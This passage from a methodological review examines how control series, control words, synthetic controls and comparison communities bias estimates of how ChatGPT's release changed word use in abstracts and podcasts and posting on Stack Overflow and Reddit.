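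A common alternative is to keep the single-series regression and add the control as an explanatory variable. Bottomley and colleagues advise against this because the control's monthly values contain random noise as well as the background trend. The noise makes the regression underestimate the control's coefficient, a problem known as attenuation bias, so the regression removes only part of the background influence and leaves the rest in the estimated effect.

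Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, used simulation to measure how much this matters. They based their data on a Scottish pilot in which police officers carried naloxone, with Glasgow as the studied series and Edinburgh as the control. The true effect was an immediate change of 2, and an unrelated event moved both series at the same moment, which is the situation a control is supposed to handle. They generated 300 datasets for each combination of conditions, with between 24 and 312 time points, and analysed them in four ways.

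| How the control enters | The series run parallel | They drift apart at a constant rate | The control's trend changes irregularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Low bias | High bias | High bias |
| Controlled segmented regression | Low bias | Low bias | Bias above 1.0 |
| Regression on the difference, with a flexible time curve | Low bias | Low bias | Low bias in long series |
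| Control as an explanatory variable | Bias of about 1.0 | Bias above 1.0 | Bias that does not shrink with more data |

When the series ran parallel and the noise was steady, the first three methods were wrong by at most 0.07, or 3.5 percent of the true effect. Using the control as an explanatory variable gave a bias of about half the true effect, which is no better than having no control.

A likely reason is that the unrelated event happened on the same date as the intervention, so the regression's step term absorbed it. The remaining variation in the control was noise, and the regression gave it almost no weight. The method therefore fails when something else happens at the same time as the release, which is when a researcher most needs a control.

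Only regression on the difference between the series, using a flexible curve called a spline, handled irregular drift. With 312 points its bias was 0.01, but it needed more than 56 points to become reliable. Manca and colleagues recommend it as a general safeguard, but they simulated only an immediate effect, so it is riskier for release studies. If an effect builds up over two years, the spline can absorb much of it as drift, and the researcher could conclude that the release had done little.

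Subtracting the control series also leaves autocorrelation in the data. When each month's error carried over 0.7 of the previous month's and the series were not parallel, the 95 percent intervals from regression on the difference contained the true effect only 81 to 87 percent of the time.

Researchers often test whether the two series ran parallel before the event and go ahead if the test finds no significant drift. Manca and colleagues measured how often this test detects a real drift. With steady noise, it did so in 80 percent of the shortest datasets, which had 12 points before the event, and in 95 percent of the longest. When the noise varied and was larger overall, it did so in about 25 percent of the shortest and 65 to 68 percent of the longest. A short, noisy corpus series will therefore usually pass the test whether or not it is parallel to its control. Even a long series that passes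 may be misleading, because the test covers only the period before the release, while the assumption is that the two series would have stayed parallel afterward if the model had not been released.

### Adding a second control

A researcher who doubts one control may add another. Linden describes a triple-difference design for this, which compares the estimated effect on the studied series with the difference between two control groups. If the same bias distorts both comparisons, subtracting one from the other should remove it.

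Linden's example is Proposition 99, which raised California's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The main control was Idaho and Montana, with Colorado as an additional control. The table shows how much more the yearly trend in cigarette packs sold per person changed in one group than in another.

| Comparison | Difference in slope change (packs per person per year) | 95 percent interval |
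|---|---|---|
| California against Idaho and Montana | −2.07 | −3.54 to −0.61 |
| California against Colorado | −1.76 | −3.24 to −0.28 |
| Colorado against Idaho and Montana | −0.31 | −2.03 to 1.41 |

The triple difference is −2.07 minus −0.31, or −1.76. This equals the comparison of California with Colorado, because Idaho and Montana cancel out. Linden acknowledges this but argues that Idaho and Montana still help to justify the causal reading. The main estimate contains no information from them, though, and its assumption reduces to parallel trends between California and Colorado. The extra control is useful for the last row of the table, which shows whether two groups that the tax should not have affected moved differently. The difference between them was not significant, but its interval includes values nearly as large as the estimated effect.

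The size of the estimate also depended on the shape of the trend. When Linden allowed each group a curved trend, the triple difference went from −1.76 to −4.45 packs a year. Both estimates are negative, but the gap between them makes it hard to say how much the law achieved.

If the data have four groups, a researcher can use a triple difference. For example, they could compare marker words with control words in a community that uses chatbots, then subtract the same comparison in a community that doesn't. This also removes any drift between the two kinds of word that both communities share. *Three's a crowd* (2026) examines such designs when the effect spreads to untreated people in the treated country but not to anyone in the comparison country. The extra subtraction cannot remove this spread, so the result is the effect on the treated group minus the effect on untreated people in the same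 country.

Agreement between controls is weaker evidence than it seems. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, show that comparing estimates from different controls reveals only the difference between their biases. Suppose the true effect is 3, and two controls each lead to an estimate of 2 because the release raised both controls by 1. The estimates agree but are both wrong, and more data would not expose the error. Both estimates also use the same studied series, so they would tend to agree even by chance. García Meixide and Ríos Insua suggest listing the assumptions the analyses share and looking for controls that would fail for different reasons. Three Reddit forums about programming would probably fail together, while a forum and a set of control words might not.

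When researchers have many candidate controls, they can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of those controls that follows the studied series as closely as possible before the release. They judge the result by ranking it among the estimates for the controls, as they would rank it among estimates for false release dates. Bottomley and colleagues point out that a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 controls.

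### Contamination

If the release also moves the control in the same direction as the studied series, the researcher subtracts part of the effect along with the background. This contamination makes the estimate too small, as may have happened in the Connecticut study. In the worked example, the control departed from its trend by 1.1 in month 36. If the release caused 0.6 of this, the true effect is 3.4, not 2.8. If it caused all of it, the single-series estimate of 3.9 is correct.

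Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise that an effect in both series points to some other event as the cause. This is less clear in a release study, because a control forum whose vocabulary shifts in 2023 may be responding to a shared influence, or its members may be using ChatGPT too. The data would look the same either way, so the control can't distinguish the two explanations. If the only doubt is about what moved the control, and both series would have responded equally to any outside event, a researcher can report 2.8 and 3.9 as the two ends of a range.

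A control series can also make the effect look larger than it is. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give the example of a policy to reduce prescriptions of one drug, with a similar drug as the control. If doctors switch to the similar drug, its prescriptions rise as those of the first drug fall, and the difference between the two overstates the policy's effect. Similarly, if authors who now avoid "delve" write "explore" instead, using "explore" as the control would overstate the decline in "delve".

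A researcher therefore needs to know the direction of the contamination before calling an estimate cautious. Watanabe and Nakayashiki plausibly argue that their comparison understated the effect of reworking some pages, because the rework may have led ChatGPT to cite the whole site more often, which would have brought more visitors to the untouched pages too.

The usual remedy is to remove any control that the event may have reached. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a study of new factories that excluded neighbouring counties because economic effects could cross county borders. According to the paper, excluding too few places leaves contaminated controls in the data, while excluding too many leaves a small control group and an imprecise estimate.

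Choosing a distant control group can limit its exposure to a factory, but does little to limit its exposure to a model available online. Most researchers in Wiley's survey were using AI tools, so there is probably no longer a scientific field with no exposure. A less exposed field can still serve as a control, but the comparison then measures the difference in exposure between the fields, and that difference may shrink while the model's effect grows.

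Suppose that each additional 10 percent of text written with a chatbot adds 1 use of a word per 10,000 words. In one year chatbots help write 20 percent of the text in the studied community and 5 percent in the control. The true effect is 2.0, but the estimate is 1.5 because the control's increase of 0.5 is subtracted. Two years later the shares are 30 and 24 percent. The true effect has risen to 3.0, but the estimate has fallen to 0.6. A reader of the controlled series would think the influence of chatbots was fading.

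Controls are least contaminated in the first months after a release, when few people have adopted the model and there is little effect to find. This problem should be less severe when only some people can use the tool, as on the petition site.

Researchers without an untouched control can also compare groups with different degrees of exposure. Fry and Hatfield's third reanalysis concerned OxyContin, a painkiller that its manufacturer reformulated in every US state at once to make it harder to abuse. In the original study, Powell, Alpert and Pacula compared states by how common misuse of the drug had been beforehand, and expected the largest effect where misuse had been highest. A study of a model release could likewise rank countries or scientific fields by how much their members use chatbots. This approach assumes that the effect increases in proportion to exposure and that fast and slow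 adopters would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The second assumption is doubtful if the fastest adopters are, for example, computer scientists in a rapidly growing field.

### How a single series failed in Oregon

Researchers can test these designs on programmes that already have a randomised trial. They keep the trial's treated group, set aside its randomised control group, and estimate the effect again with the time-series method. The difference between the two estimates is roughly the time-series method's error. Economists and education researchers call this a within-study comparison.

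Baicker and Svoronos (2019) did this without a control series in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*. In 2008 Oregon drew 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of 90,000 for Medicaid places. Because the draw was random, comparing winners with losers gives a reliable estimate of the effect. Among 24,646 people in the Portland area, winning increased emergency-department visits by 0.101 per person over about a year and a half, from an average of 1.022 among the losers.

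Baicker and Svoronos then fitted a segmented regression to the winners alone, with 31 two-week periods before the lottery and 41 after it. It estimated a statistically significant fall of 0.280 visits per person, which was in the wrong direction. The estimate was still negative when they controlled for influenza (−0.291) and when they aligned people by the date they learned of their place (−0.228). Modelling the sign-up period separately gave −0.069, which was not distinguishable from zero. A simple before-and-after comparison did better, giving +0.037, which was too low but had the right sign.

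The winners' visits had been rising before the lottery, with a cluster of high values in the last five periods. Baicker and Svoronos suggest that hospitals encouraged uninsured patients to sign up, so people who had recently needed emergency care were more likely to join the list. The regression extrapolated this temporary rise, so the end of the rise appeared as an effect of Medicaid. Labour economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip, because people tend to enter job training just after their earnings have fallen.

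A control series would have helped only if it had the same bump. The lottery's losers had it because they had also chosen to sign up, but Oregon residents who never joined the list would not have had it. The same problem arises in studies of people who choose to adopt an AI tool. Programmers may start using a coding agent because a new project requires unfamiliar languages, and the study would then need a control group of programmers starting similar projects.

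Baicker and Svoronos also report a more favourable test by Fretheim and colleagues, who reanalysed trials of nine changes to health care, such as computer prompts for doctors. Single interrupted time series agreed with the trial in eight of the nine, and adding a non-random comparison group resolved the disagreement in the ninth. However, Fretheim and colleagues used a lenient criterion, counting two results as agreeing if their 95 percent intervals overlapped.

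### How close designs with a control come to a trial

Most tests of designs with a control come from education and express the error in standard deviations, usually of schools' average scores. In *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, St. Clair, Hallberg and Cook (2016) compared the design's estimates for three school programmes with estimates from trials of the same programmes. For the two programmes where the difference between the groups' earlier trends was stable and easy to model, the estimates were within about 0.07 standard deviations of the trial's. For the third, where the earlier trends were volatile, the gap was much larger.

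Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, added four programmes from England. The gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 in absolute size and averaged 0.07. Some were positive and others negative, so their signed mean was 0.03. The two programmes whose schools had run parallel to the comparison schools had the smallest gaps, at 0.03 each. Weighting the four results by their precision raised the mean to 0.11, with a standard error of up to 0.10. The trials had standard errors of at least 0.10, so gaps of this size can't establish much about any single programme.

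Other comparisons had similar results. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (Coopersmith, Cook and colleagues, 2022) combined 12 studies and found an average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, with all but one study within 0.10 of its benchmark. *The validity of causal claims with repeated measures designs* (Anglin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied a Medicaid programme in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey and found an average bias below 0.01. In that data, regressions that modelled each group's earlier trend were slightly more biased and less precise than difference-in-differences.

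This last result shows the harm in estimating a trend that may be mostly noise. In a 2014 comparison, *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision*, St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg similarly found that more months of earlier data improved the estimate only if they modelled the difference between the groups' trends correctly, and could otherwise make it worse. The evidence favours difference-in-differences when a plot shows the series running parallel for a long time, and the controlled regression when they drift apart steadily. Neither method is reliable when the gap between the series changes erratically.

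These results are encouraging for release studies, but the conditions were easier than a release study may face. Sims and colleagues had between 2,269 and 7,228 comparison schools for each programme and projected only one year ahead, and other education researchers have found larger errors over longer periods. A release study may have one or two control communities and have to project three years ahead. The comparison schools were also largely outside the programmes, so the tests show how well a control captures shared influences but provide very little evidence about contamination. Pupils in a comparison school could not easily join another school's teaching programme, whereas members of a control forum can open a chatbot at any time.

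## Control words in the same corpus

Researchers can take a control series from the same documents they are studying. They count marker words, which language models overuse, and control words, which are comparable words that models do not favour. Both counts come from the same authors, journals and months, so researchers don't have to find a community without chatbots. However, a chatbot revising an abstract can change its control words too.

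### What control words can rule out

If scientists had begun to write more formally after 2022 for reasons unrelated to chatbots, "underscore" would have become more common, but so would formal words that models do not favour. A general move to formal prose is an unlikely explanation if only the words that models favour become more common. The same test applies to some changes in the corpus, such as the addition of a publisher whose authors write more formally.

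Control words also help researchers detect the effect of document length when they count the documents that contain a word instead of its occurrences. A longer article has more chances to contain any given word. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, recorded whether each of 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI contained each of 80 terms. In Cokyasar's sample of full texts, the average engineering article grew from 6,546 words before ChatGPT's release to 7,387 afterwards. If a word appeared at random once in every 6,546 words, about 63 percent of the earlier articles would contain it and about 68 percent of the later ones, even though its rate of use had not changed. That increase is far too small to explain why "underscores" went from 0.8 percent of MDPI articles in 2021 to 22.8 percent in 2025. Longer articles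 could explain some of the smaller rises, but Thelwall and Kousha had no control words to detect this effect.

Control words cannot rule out the possibility that the marker words became fashionable on their own. If scientists had started using "underscore" and "pivotal" more in 2023 for reasons unrelated to the model release, those words would have become more frequent while the control words stayed on trend.

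There is some evidence of such a fashion. *Delving Into PubMed Records* (Matsui, 2025) compared 135 terms associated with language models with 84 stock phrases of medical research, such as "control group" and "logistic regression". The marker terms began to rise in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and rose faster in 2023 and 2024. Matsui suggests that training chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers amplified words that were already becoming popular. If so, even a list of words taken from model output would not fully separate the models' influence from the fashion.

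Matsui scored each term by how far its 2024 frequency was from its median since 2000. By this measure, 103 of the 135 marker terms and two of the control phrases rose markedly, while seven control phrases fell. The score does not subtract a trend, so a term that had climbed steadily for 25 years could score highly even if no model had been released. Some of the 15 studies that supplied the marker terms had listed words because they became more common after ChatGPT, which made high scores likely.

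### Choosing marker words because they rose

Suppose a release has no effect on the frequencies of 10,000 words, but chance moves each one about 10 percent from its trend in a typical year. The 100 words that rose most would average about 27 percent above trend. A researcher who called them marker words and measured their rise in the same data would wrongly report a sizable effect of the release.

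Chance cannot produce the 28-fold rise in "delves", but it can inflate the average rise across a long list of words. Many such lists come mainly from a later version of the PubMed study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), in which Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary of over 15 million abstracts for words whose frequency rose abruptly.

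One remedy is to check whether a model over-uses the words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* began with 50 words that had spiked in PubMed, after removing those that a scientific advance or a world event could explain. It then compared 9,953 abstracts generated by ChatGPT with matching human abstracts from 2020 to find which of the 50 words ChatGPT also over-used. This gives a reason to connect those words with chatbots, but the list still contains only words that rose. Choosing words from model output alone, whether or not they became more common, removes this selection bias.

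Asking a chatbot to name its favourite words works less well. Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, whose suggestions included "moreover", "furthermore", "thus" and "importantly". All four appeared in fewer articles in 2025 than in 2021.

Researchers can also fix the word list in advance by taking it from another field. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* tracked the same twelve terms through six databases, though without control words. Such lists seem to carry over fairly well. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI models writing English news also over-use 22 of the 27 entries on a list for scientific English. The exceptions include "realm" and "surpass".

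A third remedy is to choose the words in one period and measure them in a later one. This should remove rises due to chance, but not rises with causes other than the model release, such as a continuing fashion.

### Marker words in 1.8 million engineering articles

Cokyasar's list of 31 marker words combines two of these remedies. Twenty-four come from published lists for biomedical abstracts and peer reviews, and Cokyasar added the other seven, including "robust" and "significant". From 2015 to 2022 the combined frequency of the 31 words stayed within 2.5 percent of a gently rising line. It later departed from that line by 82 percent, with a clear change in slope but no significant jump at the release (p = 0.14), which fits the delay in publishing articles.

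| Check | Marker words above projection |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 31 words | 81.8% |
| False release dates in November 2018, 2019 and 2020 | 3.6%, 5.1% and 6.7% |
| Leaving out one journal at a time | 79.4% to 83.1% |
| Leaving out one marker word at a time | 77.3% to 97.2% |
| Fixed weight for each journal | 72.4% |
| Regression without a level shift | 68.9% |
| The 24 words from published lists | 130.1% |
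| The 7 words Cokyasar added | 47.3% |
| 40 words chosen from abstracts before April 2024, measured afterwards | 156.0% |
| 40 words chosen from the data, none of them on the marker or control lists | 121.5% |

The estimates at false release dates use only data from before the real release, so ChatGPT cannot have affected them. The estimated effects grow as the false date approaches 2020, which fits Matsui's finding that the use of marker words was already accelerating. But the largest false effect is less than a tenth of the real one, so a mild acceleration of this kind explains little of the 82 percent.

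The seven added words weaken the estimate because they are ordinary engineering vocabulary. "Significant" alone accounted for 28 percent of all marker-word uses before the release. Use of the list with no marker words still rose by 121.5 percent, so the change in vocabulary extends well beyond the 31 words. All fourteen engineering categories also rose above trend, by amounts ranging from 38 percent in operations research to 96 percent in general engineering and computer science. A new research topic would probably have concentrated the increase in a few categories.

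A fixed list of marker words can become outdated. The marker words peaked at 58.4 uses per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December. Between the two halves of that year, "additionally" fell by 28 percent and "crucial" by 21 percent, while "robust" rose by 32 percent and "paradigm" by 78 percent. A researcher whose list contained mostly falling words could mistake a change in the models' style for a decline in use of the models.

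Marker words became more common in full texts as well as in abstracts. In a sample of 12,866 full texts, they rose by 98.6 percent. Cokyasar compares this with the 81.8 percent figure for abstracts, but that figure measures departure from trend rather than before-and-after change. The before-and-after rise in abstracts was 108 percent, slightly more than in full texts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found a similar pattern in papers on the preprint repository arXiv. Twenty words that had surged were 128 percent more frequent in abstracts in 2025 than in 2015, and 131 percent more frequent in the body of the papers.

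### Whether the four control words are enough

Cokyasar's control words are "moreover", "vital", "holistic" and "state-of-the-art". Together they fell 15.6 percent below their projection in the monthly series, which Cokyasar takes as evidence against a general shift to formal prose. A separate sample with frequencies for each word shows how much this result depends on one of them.

| Control word | Share of control-word uses, 2015–2022 | Departure from trend, 2023–2025 | Reason to doubt that models left it alone |
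|---|---|---|---|
| moreover | 71% | −19% | Models seem to avoid it |
| state-of-the-art | 18% | −3% | Its rapid growth probably follows research topics |
| vital | 8% | +1% | On a published list of words that AI over-uses |
| holistic | 3% | +14% | On the same list |

In this sample, the four control words together fell 121 uses per million short of their projection. "Moreover" accounts for all of the shortfall, and the other three together were almost exactly on trend. One word therefore largely determines the control result, though four words can be enough when they are common and independent of each other. Cokyasar tested the marker result by leaving out each marker word in turn but reports no such test for the control words.

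The fall is also only relative to a straight-line projection. The four words were about 15 percent more frequent in 2023–2025 than in 2015–2022, but the projected rise was larger. In the full texts, where Cokyasar could compare only before and after, they rose by 4.5 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero.

A control word that falls at the release may itself be affected by it. "Moreover" had been climbing, and its fitted line reached about 575 uses per million words in 2022, but it then averaged 500. Thelwall and Kousha found that the share of MDPI articles containing "moreover" halved, from 3.9 percent in 2021 to 2.0 percent in 2025, and concluded that models seem to avoid the word. Their shares are too low for a word that appears about once in every 2,000 words of engineering abstracts, probably because their search missed "Moreover" capitalized at the start of a sentence. The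 direction of the change still agrees with Cokyasar's result. When a chatbot polishes a paragraph, it may replace "moreover" with "additionally", which is one of the marker words.

If the release displaced the control words, it lowered their use while raising that of the marker words, and subtracting the control would overstate the effect. Dividing Cokyasar's marker result by the control result would raise the estimate from 82 to 115 percent. Cokyasar uses the control words only to check the direction of the effect. But a displaced word is a poor check too, because a fashion for formal prose could have been raising the use of "moreover" while chatbots lowered it by more.

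"Vital" and "holistic" could have the opposite problem. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews that supplied some of Cokyasar's marker words, lists both among the 100 adjectives that AI over-uses. Cokyasar chose the four control words believing that they were on no published list of words models favour. Matsui's marker terms also include the phrase "vital role". If chatbots raised the use of these two words, the control would be too high and the estimated effect too small. The two words are rare, so the bias would be slight.

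Unaffected words may be hard to find in scientific prose. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13 percent of the 71,993 words it examined changed significantly in frequency. Plain, general words tended to become less common and more formal, specialised ones more common, though only some of the changes were attributable to language models. Plain control words could therefore decline because words that models prefer displace them, while formal ones could rise because models favour them too. A safer approach is to have a model revise older texts and choose many control words from those whose frequency hardly changes.

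Cokyasar calls the design descriptive because there is "no comparable body of writing that the tools left untouched". New editorial templates, a different mix of research or more authors writing in a second language could also change the wording in ways similar to chatbots. The control words make some of these explanations less likely, but they cannot show what the same journals would have published without ChatGPT.

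### Synonyms as a baseline for podcasts

Unscripted speech avoids part of the displacement problem, because a chatbot cannot replace one word with another in a conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared two periods in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. About half the words came from before 2022, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and the rest from 2023 to 2025.

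The marker words came from a list of 34 words that language models over-use, of which 20 occurred in the transcripts. The baseline was a list of synonyms, such as "explore", "investigate" and "probe" for "delve", of which 87 occurred. The marker words rose by about 23 percent on average (z = 3.7), and the synonyms by about 3 percent, which was not significant. Among the synonyms, 42 rose and 45 fell.

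The z-score of 3.7 probably overstates the certainty, because the formula appears to allow for random variation in the counts but not for real differences between words. Individual words ranged from a 41 percent fall for "groundbreaking" to a 141 percent rise for "surpass". Treating each of the 20 words as a single observation gives nearly the same average change, but that average is only about 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is weaker evidence of a rise.

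The results for individual words were mixed. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but it appeared only a few dozen times in each period and the rise was not significant. "Realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. "Align" rose significantly, perhaps because more guests were discussing how to align AI with human values.

Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022 so that each podcast would contribute equally to both periods. But episode lengths changed, and Lex Fridman's podcast went from about 21 percent of the words to 31 percent. Some of the change in vocabulary could therefore reflect one host and his guests. Comparing against synonyms would expose this only if the extra Fridman material also contained more of the synonyms.

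Synonyms are also a risky baseline in written text. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (Galpin, Anderson and Juzek, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, used PubMed abstracts to test whether rising words replace their synonyms, for example whether "crucial" displaces "essential". It found that whole groups of related words tended to shift together. A baseline of synonyms would then rise with the marker words and hide part of the effect. There is little sign of this in the podcasts, where the synonyms hardly moved.

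The main weakness is that Anderson and colleagues compare only two periods, so they cannot tell whether the marker words were already rising in speech before 2022. They compare the rise with the spread of "dude" and "touch base", which happened without chatbots, and conclude that "there is no counterfactual".

### Building a synthetic control for one word

The latest version of the study by Yakura and colleagues estimates a counterfactual for each word. It covers 824,634 podcast episodes, published up to April 2026, that a classifier judged to be unscripted, and measures the share of episodes each month that contain a given word. A language model checked uses of the marker words in context so that mentions of Taylor Swift, for example, did not count towards "swift".

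A word's GPT score measures how much ChatGPT prefers it, without relying on whether the word has become more common. Three OpenAI models revised thousands of human texts, nearly all from before ChatGPT, and the score compares how often each word appeared in the originals and in the revisions. It is high for "delve" and near zero for words that the models neither add nor remove.

The researchers then built a synthetic control for each word, which is a weighted mix of control series. Suppose a word appears in 3 percent of episodes before the release, and two other words, called donors, appear in 2 and 6 percent. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a mix that matches the studied word, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If the donors rise to 2.4 and 6.4 percent after the release, the mix predicts 3.4 percent for the studied word. If the word actually reaches 4.4 percent, it is 1 percentage point above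 its synthetic control. With many months of data, the researcher picks the weights that give the closest match over the whole period before the release.

For each word, Yakura and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because speakers might substitute these for the studied word.
2. From the rest, they kept the half of the vocabulary with GPT scores nearest zero, so that ChatGPT was less likely to have affected the donors.
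3. They chose the 100 words whose frequencies had moved most like the studied word's over the six years before the release, after smoothing out monthly noise.
4. They chose weights that could not be negative and had to add up to one, which prevents the mix from going outside the range of its donors.

The synthetic control for "delve" consists mainly of "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", which together have 82 percent of the weight and are unrelated to "delve". Choosing donors by past frequency rather than meaning avoids the contamination that affects synonyms, but it gives no reason to expect the frequencies of "delve" and "Mars" to keep moving together. Interest in Mars depends on space missions. With 100 candidates and a smoothed series that has only a few distinct rises and falls in six years, a good match could easily be a coincidence.

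### What the synthetic controls show

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 percent above its synthetic control in months 13 to 18 after the release (95 percent interval 22 to 63 percent). Anderson and colleagues found a similar rise of 47 percent in a much smaller collection but could not distinguish it from chance. The excess over the control was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts. In a sample from all categories it was 9 percent, with an interval that included zero, and in sports podcasts "delve" was slightly below its control.

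Yakura and colleagues then fitted a regression to the gap between each word and its control that allowed the slope to change at the release. Of the 36 words in the top 1 percent of GPT scores, 28 had a positive slope change, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero for 13 of them. The other eight had a negative slope change, two of them credibly so. One of those was "underscore", which had the largest rise of any marker word in Cokyasar's abstracts. The average slope change was 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7 percent a year.

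The results of the two podcast studies differ for some words. "Crucial" and "groundbreaking" became less frequent in Anderson and colleagues' data but accelerated relative to their synthetic controls in Yakura and colleagues'. The methods may explain part of the difference, because a word can speed up relative to its earlier trend and still be less common than it was in 2019. Anderson and colleagues had no way to account for that trend.

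### How well the checks work

To test whether the gap for "delve" could have arisen by chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis on each of its 100 donor words. For each word, they divided the error after the release by the error before it. "Delve" had the largest ratio of all 101 words, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.01. Other choices of donors or weights gave weaker results, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.09. The highest came from a version with only ten donors, where 0.09 was the lowest possible value.

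They also tried every month as a possible break, comparing the 24 months before each candidate date with the 18 months after it. For the 28 dates whose windows ended before ChatGPT's release, the average slope change of the top 36 words was close to zero (0.0004). The average change was 0.033 at the real date and peaked at 0.042 in September 2023. The p-value was 0.034, the lowest possible with 28 false dates, though their windows overlap heavily.

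A more serious weakness of this check is that the weights were chosen to keep the gap small throughout the six years before the release, so any false date in those years should show little change. Yakura and colleagues describe refitting the regression at each false date but do not mention refitting the synthetic controls. Across all 3,535 words, most of which ChatGPT does not favour, the median slope of the gap was 0.001 before the release, and the median change in slope afterwards was 0.015, ignoring direction. Some of the difference arises because 18 months give a noisier slope than six years, but ordinary words also drifted away from their controls once the fitting period ended. A fairer test would build each synthetic control using only data from before the false date.

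A comparison between words is more convincing because it uses only the period after the release, when the frequency of any word could drift. The average slope change was 0.004 for the whole vocabulary and 0.030 for the words with the top 1 percent of GPT scores. When Yakura and colleagues shuffled the scores among the words, the average for a group of 36 words exceeded 0.013 only about one time in twenty. The pattern remained when they excluded "delve" and when they used the other ways of choosing donors.

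Words that ChatGPT avoids showed no matching fall. The average slope change for the bottom 1 percent was −0.002, well within the range expected by chance. A fall would have strengthened the case for ChatGPT's influence, because few other causes would move both groups in opposite directions. But listeners may pick up a new word from a chatbot without giving up an old one. The stability of the avoided words suggests that displacement is less of a problem in speech than in edited abstracts, where "moreover" fell.

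The synthetic control still requires that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words. Yakura and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this, since ChatGPT may have changed language in general. The study therefore measures how much more the words ChatGPT favours rose than neutral ones, which is narrower than ChatGPT's total effect on speech.

The rise in "delve" did not last. In the six months from November 2025 to April 2026, its use was 15 percent below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts, though the interval ran from −35 to +8 percent. In the sample from all categories, it was 35 percent below. The decline is consistent with the publicity about "delve" as a sign of AI writing and with newer models' weaker tendency to use it. This is the least certain part of the estimate, because the data used to choose the mix of "arc", "dose" and "Mars" that predicts the word's use ended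 three years earlier.

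## Control communities and the dispute over online help-seeking

A chatbot that edits a text can change its control words along with its marker words, so it is hard to find an unaffected control inside the same documents. Researchers who study the number of posts instead of word choice can look for controls in other communities. Several teams have used post counts to test whether people asked each other for help online less often once ChatGPT was available. Their estimates range from a 25 percent fall to no fall, partly because they chose different comparisons.

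### Four estimates and their comparisons

The largest estimate concerns Stack Overflow and comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). The paper compares the site's weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023 with those of four other question-and-answer sites. Two cover mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled poorly. The other two are the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Relative to these four sites, Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15 percent over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 percent by the end of that period.

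The 25 percent figure is a poor measure of help-seeking because it counts answers as well as questions. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 percent, which was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Stack Overflow had been losing about 7,000 weekly posts a year since 2016, but it lost 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), gave each site its own straight-line trend and still estimated an average fall of 16 percent, so a steady drift between the sites does not explain the result. Something that affected only Stack Overflow, such as its ban on ChatGPT-written answers, could explain it, because Stack Overflow is the only site tested for an effect.

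Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, counted daily questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics and daily posts in Reddit communities on matching topics, from October 2022 to March 2023. For both platforms, the control was the same topics over the same months a year earlier. They found a marked fall in Stack Overflow questions but no detectable fall in Reddit posts.

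*The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities* (Gao and Hahn, 2025) found that posting fell on Reddit. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, the study compared 17 advice communities with the same communities a year earlier and estimated a fall of 0.227 posts per 10,000 members per day, or 8.3 percent of the average. An earlier summary of the project by the National University of Singapore covers 20 communities and reports that comments also fell.

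Posts per member can fall even if nobody posts less. If a community's membership grew by 9 percent while its posts stayed the same, posts per member would fall by 8.3 percent. A study that counts total posts could then find no change in the same communities.

The fourth study has no control series. In *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, Koonchanok (2026) fitted a segmented regression to monthly posts on r/Sat, a Reddit forum about the SAT, the American university admissions test. Koonchanok omitted a control on the grounds that ChatGPT's release "affected all users simultaneously". Requests for explanations of test questions had been falling by 1.7 percent a month and showed no significant change in level or slope after the release. Requests for strategy advice had been drifting down but grew after the release, with a slope change of about 4.5 percent a month.

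The abstract reports no immediate fall in any subject, but the results show one of about 14 percent in mathematics (p = 0.026). A positive slope change would have cancelled this fall after about nine months. Both estimates are uncertain because there are only 16 months of data before the release. The SAT also moved from paper to computer in 2023 and 2024, which would have prompted new questions about strategy even without chatbots.

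### What a comparison with the year before removes

Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing communities with themselves a year earlier leaves any long-running trend in the estimate. This is true of a simple comparison between one winter and the next. If a forum's monthly post count falls by 1.6 percent every month, it will be about 18 percent lower each winter than the winter before, with or without a chatbot release.

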